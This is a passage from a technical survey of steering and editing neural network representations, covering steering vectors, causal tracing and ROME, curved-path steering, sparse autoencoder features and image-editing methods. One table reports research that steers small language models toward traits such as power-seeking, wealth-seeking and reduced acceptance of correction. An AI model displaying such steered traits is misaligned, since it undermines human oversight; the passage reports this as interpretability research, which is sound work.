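Venkatesh and Kurapath still take this result as support for their claim, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits further by only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as this replacement did. But a ratio in this range is expected from geometry. Adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector moves it by √2 times that length. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios range from 0.67 to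 0.73. Llama's are lower because v changed its logits more than the perpendicular vectors did, which suggests that v is special, at least in this model.

The steering may also have been too weak for the classifier test. If v hardly changes a text's formality score, steering with v plus any harmless vector will give a similar score. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, and they tested strengths up to 3, but they report no effect size comparing steered with unsteered text. Steering with −v would have been a simple control, because if text steered with v and text steered with −v get similar scores, similar scores can't show that two other vectors are equivalent.

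The same doubt applies to their most striking example. For sentiment in Llama, they compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variation. The two had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19. The negative sign means little, because a principal component has no preferred sign and reversing it would make the cosine +0.54. If steering was strong, they should have tested the component in both directions, and at least one should have moved sentiment the wrong way. With weak steering, almost any two vectors would have produced similar texts.

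Some results also went against equivalence. In a test with several kinds of prompt, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. Braun provides better evidence that several vectors can have the same effect. He computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. The success of a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that it is the model's only direction for a concept, though the tests of random vectors don't establish how many alternatives there are.

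### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

If a change at one layer makes a model give a new answer, the old answer may have been stored in a different layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing facts in a model's weights, not its activations. For example, they edited the model to answer "Sweden" instead of "Spain" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

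To locate a fact, they used causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the probability of the correct answer. For a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one place in the network. The more the correct answer recovers, the more information about the fact that place carries.

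Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, then edited each fact separately at nine layers. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in a layer so that the subject leads to the new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effect.

They found no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

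These percentages slightly overstate the result, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods. Across four methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the researchers made the editing task resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject's name.

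Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at an earlier or later layer can override a fact that the model builds up over several layers. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Tracing may still correctly show where information passes through the network, but where a change would be most effective is a separate question. The converse also matters for steering, because many researchers have treated a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines that inference.

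### The days of the week on a circle

Steering with a fixed vector also assumes that the path between two concepts is straight. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and Thursday at 154. Adding increasing multiples of the difference between Thursday and Monday moves an activation from Monday along the chord between them. At the halfway point, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre.

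| Share of the path | Straight path: distance from centre | Straight path: nearest day | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Monday | Monday |
| 1/3 | 0.39 | Monday, 0.65 away | Tuesday |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | Tuesday and Wednesday, both 0.81 away | Halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday |
| 2/3 | 0.39 | Thursday, 0.65 away | Wednesday |
| 1 | 1.00 | Thursday | Thursday |

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the midpoint of the straight path is not close to any day. The model has probably never continued a sentence from such an activation. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

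In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and connected them in calendar order with a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and ages. The days and months formed loops, and the letters and ages formed open curves.

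If h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the starting and final answers, the straight path is

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

with t running from 0 to 1. The curved path is

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Here u₀ and u₁ are positions along the fitted curve, and s maps a position to an activation. For the circle, u is an angle and s(u) = (cos u, sin u). Both formulas interpolate at a steady rate, but the second does so in the curve's coordinate, u.

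Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's outputs, treating the probabilities of the possible answers as a point in another space. They then asked whether distances between answers in the activations match distances along this output curve. Finally, they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on each path and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. For an output p and a point q on the curve, the distance is

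−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. The researchers use the nearest q and add up the distances over the path to get its output energy. A lower energy means that the outputs look more like those the model gives without steering.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: along curve | Correlation with output distances: straight | Output energy: curved path | Output energy: straight path |
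|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path, probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

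The curved path has a built-in advantage in this test because it runs through the average activations for the answers in between, where we would expect normal outputs, while the straight path passes through normal activations only at its ends. The experiments also used layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the answer. The same match near the middle of the network would be more surprising.

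A test in the opposite direction is harder to explain this way. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the activation curve. In all four tasks, the search found paths that bent in the same way as the activation curve and were closer to it than straight lines were. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored 0.42 and 0.24. The match for ages is far from complete. This search is closely related to the pullback metric, which measures latent steps by their effect on the output.

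The curved path is mostly useful to someone who wants an intermediate value or doesn't know in advance how far to go. Both paths end at the same activation, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve.

### Two coordinates and a moving car

A sharper test of local editing needs two properties that can change separately. Wurgaft and colleagues used a task in which ordinary words stand for the squares of a 5 by 5 grid. The prompt lists the words that a random walk visits, and after enough steps the model predicts words from neighbouring squares. The words aren't arranged this way in ordinary text, so the model must infer the grid from the prompt.

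They fitted a curved sheet to the activations, with one coordinate for the row and one for the column. Moving along the row coordinate shifted the predicted position smoothly from row to row within the same column, and moving along the column coordinate shifted it smoothly from column to column within the same row. On the straight path, predictions jumped between the endpoints. Distances along the sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. The evidence that the two coordinates can be controlled separately comes from plots averaged over five prompts. A leakage score, such as the average change of column for each row moved, would make this result easier to compare with the image edits in earlier sections.

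They also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up speed to leave a valley. An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the model predicts the next frame. The encodings for different car positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions can have nearby encodings. Frames decoded along the straight line between encodings for opposite sides of the valley showed a blurred or ambiguous car that jumped to its destination. Frames decoded along the curve showed the car moving smoothly up the hill.

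Here the frames are better evidence than the correlations. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But they calculated the "output" probabilities for position from how close an encoding is to the average encoding for each position. Both curves come from the same 64 numbers, so a close match between them is expected. The decoder that draws the frames isn't used in this calculation, so its smooth pictures are a separate confirmation.

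### Changing a mean without changing the spread

A straight path can also cause leakage. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the bell curve's mean and standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations followed a smoothly curved path.

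They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. With the usual difference of averages, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but spread much more widely than they should have. Following the curved path moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. For comparison, choosing at random between the two original bell curves gives a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. The straight edit behaves somewhat like such a mixture, although averaging activations is not the same as averaging probabilities.

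However, the model itself does not always follow the bend. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This makes sense, because a sudden change is a reason to be uncertain. A wide prediction is therefore an error if the user wanted to change only the mean, but it is natural for the model in some contexts.

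A good path can also have a limited range. Using a different method, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for each of several means and steered along a smooth curve through the probes' directions. This preserved the spread from a mean of 300 to about 500, but not all the way to 700. A probe that separated neighbouring means was also less accurate on means further away. Both results suggest that a direction can be useful nearby but not valid along the whole curve.

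### Why a linear probe can miss the bend

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a curved representation of the number of characters in the current line. The model needs this count to start new lines in the right place when it continues text with a fixed line width. A linear probe predicted the count from the activations after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. By that measure alone, the count appears to lie along a single direction.

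The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still recover a value from a curved path, as a spiral staircase shows. At angle u, the staircase's position is (cos u, sin u, u), so its height gives u exactly. But raising only the height from 0 to π moves a point from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, π), while the staircase at that height is at (−1, 0, π). The probe would still give the intended value, π, even though the point had left the staircase. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the bends help the model keep many counts distinct without giving each one its own dimension.

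Two interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing the dimensions that hold it greatly harmed predictions only when the next token was a line break, which makes the effect unusually specific. The researchers also changed the count in a prompt whose current line had 42 characters. With μ_c as the average activation for count c, the edit is

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They applied the edit at the last two tokens in three early layers, which changed whether the model broke the line. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to cause this change.

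This edit adds a difference of averages, as ordinary steering does. But the vector depends on both the current count and the new one, because the curve's direction changes along its length. A single "more characters" vector would work only over a short stretch of the curve. The researcher must also know that the line has 42 characters before making the edit.

### Concepts without a known order

Days, ages, grid positions and character counts all have a known order, which the researchers used to fit their curves. That order is not always obvious from the activations. For the seven days of the week, 360 different loops visit each day's point once, and all of them pass through normal activations at those points. The researchers know from the calendar which loop is in the right order. If the points are well spaced, the shortest loop might also recover the order, but this is less reliable when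 the points are noisy or the curve folds back, as it does for the car.

Sarfati and colleagues point out that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons should not show the smooth pattern they found for means, because no continuous scale links these animals. A smooth curve through their activations would be easy to draw, but the points between the animals might mean nothing. In an earlier test with unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the output changed in a single jump. For categories like these, a user may need only the activations at the two ends of a path.

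Sycophancy and refusal are harder cases. They seem to come in degrees, but nobody has a list of their levels, and they appear over whole responses rather than in a single next token. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether such concepts lie on a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues expect the geometric approach to become difficult for concepts that are hard to quantify.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, offer a method that needs only examples with and without a behaviour. It has three steps:

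1. Map the activations into a space that includes products of two or three coordinates, and keep the main directions of variation there. Straight lines in this new space can correspond to curves in the original one.
2. Subtract the average position of the examples without the behaviour from that of the examples with it, and shift the current activation along the difference.
3. Find an ordinary activation that approximately matches the shifted position, then add back the part of the original activation that the new space did not capture.

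The resulting shift can differ in direction and length from one activation to another. This might help with a problem Tan and colleagues found, where one vector pushed some inputs the right way and others the wrong way. Raval and colleagues grouped activations from one behaviour's examples and computed a vector for each group. These vectors differed considerably from the overall vector.

They compared the method with a difference of averages on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. For the first four traits in the table, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the trait. For the others, they are increases in the rating out of 100 that another model gave to open-ended text.

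| Trait | Llama: curved | Llama: straight | Phi: curved | Phi: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

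Raval and colleagues' method won 10 of these 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one, although they write that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering. It won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight with open-ended text. The gains on multiple-choice questions are often large. For rudeness in Llama, however, the straight vector was more than three times as effective.

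It is also uncertain whether curvature explains the gains. To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained VAEs on the activations and divided the length of the shortest decoded path between two points by the straight-line distance between them in the VAE's latent space. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence of a curved space, but a decoder can stretch distances without curving the surface. In the linear face model, a step of 1 changes the mouth curve by 10 or the hair brightness by 20, so the ratio is 10 in one direction and 20 in the other, although the decoded surface is flat. Raval and colleagues' tests on artificial spheres are more informative because they set the curvature themselves. In those tests, curved steering had a clear advantage on strongly curved surfaces but little on nearly flat ones.

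The comparison on language models measures how much of the desired trait each method can produce, but not what else changes. Text rated 100 for rudeness could also be less fluent or fail to answer the question, as often happened with strong steering in AxBench. Comparing the two methods at equal rudeness would show whether the curved path causes fewer of these problems or only makes the text ruder.

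## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions from a network's activations alone, and people work out afterwards what each direction does. To compute a steering vector, by contrast, a researcher must first choose a concept and collect examples of it.

### More concepts than coordinates

A network may represent more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition, an idea that Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trace to Elhage and colleagues (2022). It works as long as few of the concepts occur together. Suppose that three concepts share a space of two coordinates, with directions 120 degrees apart:

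f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so replacing negative values with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). No single coordinate identifies a concept, since all three concepts change the first coordinate.

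Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions. Jedryszek and Crook note that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035, so a network could use thousands of directions that barely interfere with one another.

### How the autoencoder separates them

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form. For an activation h,

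z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The encoder turns h into a longer list of non-negative strengths z. Each column of W_dec is one learned feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features, weighted by z. Training minimises the loss L, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. A common variant called TopK keeps only the k largest strengths and does not need the λ term.

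The penalty is necessary because a long list of features can produce the same activation in many ways. In the example, the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both decode to (1, 0) with zero reconstruction error. The first set adds up to 1 and the second to 4, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature.

We turn up feature i by adding a multiple of its column fᵢ to the activation, h′ = h + αfᵢ, and turn it off by subtracting zᵢfᵢ. Neither edit changes the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

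### Edits at chosen places in an image

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can draw a picture in one step. They trained an autoencoder for each of four blocks in its U-Net, using the update that the block adds to its input. The update is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with a vector at each, and the same 5,120 features serve every position. An edit changes the update Δ at position (i, j) to

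Δ′ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼf.

The user paints the strengths A over part of the grid, and the feature f supplies the change to make there.

To measure the effect, Surkov and colleagues used 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for a pig or a bunny. They generated both pictures from the same noise and outlined the animals with a segmentation network. They then subtracted some of one animal's features within its outline and added some of the other's. They used CLIP to measure how well the result matched the new prompt, and LPIPS to measure how much the picture had changed.

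They compared these edits with transferring individual neurons and with transferring the whole update inside the outline. At the same LPIPS, learned features gave a higher CLIP score in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, and in one example the object moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. LPIPS was measured over the whole picture, so it includes both the intended change and any leakage. Transferring the whole update also worked well, and the main advantage of the features is that a user can transfer fewer of them for a finer edit.

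The features also worked when SDXL Turbo took four steps, and in SDXL, the slower model it was made from. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) added features to chosen areas of the image at a middle layer of the much larger FLUX.1. The edit often produced the pattern that normally activates the feature, but only when the prompt suited it. For example, a feature for anime style changed a picture generated from "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". Editing at every step left visible flaws, so the paper's examples edit only the first five of seven steps. The evidence is sample pictures, which don't show how much leakage is typical.

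Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, measured leakage directly as the LPIPS change outside a mask around the object, using 1,000 edits such as making a dress red. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged their vectors from SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, places images and text in one space. For the red dress, they then chose the feature whose average best matched the difference between the text vectors for "red dress" and "dress". The edit added this one feature inside the mask at every denoising step.

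They compared it with two references. One generated a new picture from a prompt that described the edited scene, with the same starting noise. The other generated the same new picture, but used it only to compute how its activations differed from the original ones, then added that difference inside the mask. The table gives results for two one-step models, with all values multiplied by 1,000. Gain is the increase in how well the masked area matches the requested description.

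| Edit | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change outside mask | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Nitro-1-PixArt: change outside mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 |
| Difference of activations | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 |
| One feature, best autoencoder | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | 54–55 |

A single feature achieved much of the gain and changed the surroundings far less than a new prompt did. The difference of activations, confined by the same mask, changed the surroundings about as little, so most of this locality probably comes from the mask. On SANA-Sprint, the single feature had a smaller gain than the difference of activations and changed the surroundings more. The practical advantage of using a single feature is that it doesn't require generating the target picture first.

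The gains are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength that gave the largest gain in each case. Even a random direction would probably show a positive gain if its strength were chosen this way, and the main comparison does not include random directions. Stronger edits can also be worse. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the mask without improving the dress.

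### Editing one word of the prompt

Instead of marking an area, a user can choose a word. Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the output of T5, the network that turns prompts into vectors for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. To find a direction for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and keep the features whose strengths rise most in proportion. They combine the results from 100 such pairs into a single direction d. The edit changes the vector e of one token, such as "woman", to

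e′ = decode(encode(e) + ωd),

where ω sets the strength. The decoder is linear, so for a given ω this adds the same vector to any token. The autoencoder's main contribution is therefore to choose that vector. The edit grows during denoising, so that it has little effect while the layout forms.

Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 edits of generated pictures of people, each at three to five strengths. They measured how well the original was preserved with LPIPS over the whole picture, and whether the edit succeeded with a model that answers questions about images. SAEdit balanced the two better than the other methods. These included Concept Sliders, which trains a small set of weights for each edit, and FLUX.1 Kontext, which follows written instructions. People who compared the results side by side preferred SAEdit's preservation of the original 59% to 73% of the time, depending on the other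 method.

In sample pictures, SAEdit aged one person and left another unchanged. But choosing a single word does not separate attributes that the image model links. For example, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green turned it into a cartoon.

### Features across noise levels

An autoencoder trained at one step may miss how a concept's representation changes during denoising. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) therefore learned a single set of 10,240 features from four blocks of SDXL across all 50 denoising steps. These features left 40% of the variance in the updates unexplained. Features linked to a concept were active mostly in an early block when denoising began and in later blocks as it continued, so an edit to one block may miss the concept at some noise levels.

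Lei and Yao remove a concept by finding ten features for it in each block and subtracting them during generation. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 of the original pictures and one of the edited ones. With the best of five earlier methods, it flagged 16. These counts measure how completely an edit removes the concept, but they don't measure leakage, because an edit that ruined every picture would also score well.

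Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, looked for features that show when something appears in the image during denoising. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six noise levels. A linear rule could predict about two thirds of the variance at each later level from the level before, so they trained the autoencoder on the first activation and on the part of each later activation that the rule did not predict. Most of the resulting features acted mainly at one stage of denoising.

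The researchers tested this by switching the prompt at one of four known points during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. The five features that changed most in the edited area identified the correct point in 60% of 1,160 cases. Features from an autoencoder trained on the unprocessed activations did so in 25%, the same as guessing. In image editing, most differences between designs were within the margin of error when compared at equal image distortion, so the new features are better for identifying when a change happened than for making one.

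### Two runs can learn different features

If learned features are properties of the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

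On one layer of Llama 3 8B, separate training runs shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, they shared 42%, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs. Larger sets of features overlapped less. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so each run misses some features that people could understand.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about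 10% in at most 5%.

The 30% and 0.75 figures are compatible because they come from different models and tests. The Llama autoencoders had eight times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

Features can also fail to reappear even when every run finds the same structure. Suppose a model represents colours on a wheel in a plane, and one autoencoder learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. Yet either set can reconstruct any point in the plane. The runs differ only in the directions they use to describe a plane that is already in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues note that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about concepts with several dimensions.

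The unstable features in GPT-2 fit this explanation. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for its own. But these features effectively occupy about 60% of the dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer support in a simulation, where they placed 80 artificial features in general positions in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, and the 20 about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a plane can make them unstable, but not that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2.

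Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, and this still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. Many unstable features respond to word fragments or punctuation. A feature that several runs have found is therefore a better choice for a user who wants a lasting control.

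### Plausible explanations from random networks

A plausible explanation of a feature does not show that the feature comes from what the model has learned. In automatic explanation, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues credit Heap and colleagues (2025) with showing that features from language models with random weights can also get plausible explanations.

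A likely reason is that random layers preserve information about words, as in the earlier test on Pythia-160m, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and again found features with high explanation scores. But few of these features reappeared across runs, so reproducibility distinguished the trained network from the random one better than explanation scores did.

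Random directions in a trained network are another control. Olson and colleagues tested whether features of the image network DINOv2 respond to whole categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 features learned by the autoencoder, 479 matched a category almost exactly, compared with six of the same number of random vectors and none of the network's 61,440 original coordinates. The autoencoder therefore finds structure that random directions mostly miss, although only about one feature in a thousand passed this strict test.

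### Curved concepts

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of a few directions, which works poorly for curves. If activations lie on a circle of radius 1, like the one for the days of the week, and only one feature can be active at a time, a point at an angle θ from the nearest feature's direction has an error of sin θ. The largest error is 0.43 with seven evenly spaced features and 0.22 with fourteen. To keep the error small, the autoencoder breaks one concept into many features, each covering a short arc.

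Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied this with 844 published autoencoders for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 language models. The shape of a layer's activations helped predict how fast reconstruction error fell as the number of features grew, and was a better predictor than the layer's depth alone. They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. The surface's number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell as features were added, and its curvature governed how much error remained with the largest number of features.

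Turning up one feature can push the activation off the circle, just as ordinary steering can. Moving around the circle would require turning one feature down while turning the next one up.

### Choosing features that steer

Directions from sparse autoencoders steered poorly on AxBench, the benchmark of 500 concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the choice of feature is often the problem. The encoder determines when a feature is active and the decoder determines what it adds to the activation, so a feature can be active on one concept but steer toward another.

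Two scores for a feature are based on the tokens that its decoder vector would most directly promote. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is turned up. In tests of single features in Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered significantly better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Computing the output score involves turning the feature up, so choosing features by this score is partly a matter of trying them out.

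In Xu and colleagues' image edits, a better match between feature and description increased the gain but did not reliably reduce leakage. They suggest a similar explanation, which is that they chose features by the patches that activate them, while leakage depends on what the decoder vector adds.

Selection can also miss useful features that are similar to one another, because a long list of features often splits one concept among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal, and that features close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. Some features hardly steer at all. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept only features that had at least a small effect on the output. Even so, 2.7% of them did not respond within the tested range of strengths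 at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model, and 46% did not respond at layer 36.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Among the features that remained usable, the share found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. They then steered the model with randomly chosen features, and another model judged whether the text had moved towards each feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

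The penalty also cut the number of usable features from 16,384 to 1,699, and a shorter list made without the penalty might have worked as well. The success rates cover only features with a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

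## Inversion, sliders and written instructions

Unlike a generated picture, a photograph does not come with a latent vector. To edit the photograph, a user must either find a latent vector that reproduces it, which researchers call inversion, or use a model that takes the photograph itself as input.

### Finding a latent vector for a photograph

Inversion by optimisation starts with a guess w, decodes it with the generator G, and adjusts w in small steps to reduce the difference Δ(x, G(w)) between the photograph x and the decoded image. The search must be repeated for every photograph. Inversion by encoder trains a second network to output a suitable w in a single pass. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, report that optimisation usually reproduces the photograph more closely but produces vectors that are harder to edit.

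A single w cannot reproduce every photograph, so most StyleGAN methods search W+, where each layer has its own vector. This gives closer copies, but it allows combinations of vectors the generator never received in training, and each vector can lie outside the range the mapping network produces.

Tov and colleagues generated a car from an ordinary w, then inverted the picture into a separate vector for each layer. The result looked much like the original. The same edits worked well when applied to the original w but warped the car's shape when applied to the inverted vectors. Since the two starting pictures were so similar, the difference must come mainly from where the vectors lie in the latent space.

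They then compared two encoders. The first was trained only to reproduce photographs. The second gives layer i the vector w + Δᵢ, and its training penalises large Δᵢ to keep the layers' vectors similar. It has a further penalty from a network that learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from the mapping network's. The researchers tested both encoders on 5,000 generated faces whose vectors they knew. The average distance from the true vectors was 365 units for the first encoder and 58 for the second.

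The table gives each encoder's reproduction error and the share of answers in which 87 people judged the penalised encoder's picture more realistic.

| Pictures | Error (LPIPS), plain encoder | Error (LPIPS), penalised encoder | Penalised preferred, before editing | Penalised preferred, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56% | 86% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74% | 82% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 94% | 87% |

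Faces give the clearest evidence of a trade-off. People were almost evenly divided on the reproductions but strongly preferred the penalised encoder's edits, even though it copied the photographs less exactly. With horses, the preference was even stronger before editing, so better starting pictures could explain the whole result. With cars, the penalised encoder gave more realistic edits with no measurable drawback.

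Automatic realism scores often differed from the raters' judgments and from each other. The raters judged only realism, so they could prefer a convincing edit even if it changed the hair or background. The study therefore shows that vectors close to those used in training give edits that look more realistic, but doesn't measure leakage.

### Inversion in diffusion models

Running DDIM backwards turns a photograph into a noisy image, but the reversal is only approximate. To go from x_s to a noisier image x_t, we need the network's noise estimate at x_t, which we have not found yet. The usual procedure substitutes the estimate at x_s:

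x_t ≈ √α_t · f_s(x_s) + √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_s, s).

Each substitution causes a small error, and the errors accumulate. Strengthening the prompt's influence amplifies them, so the regenerated photograph may differ visibly from the original before anyone has edited it.

A simpler method adds an intermediate amount of random noise to the photograph and denoises the result with a new prompt. When α_t is 0.5, the photograph and the noise have equal weight, so the network must generate new fine detail. Adding more noise allows a larger edit but keeps less of the original.

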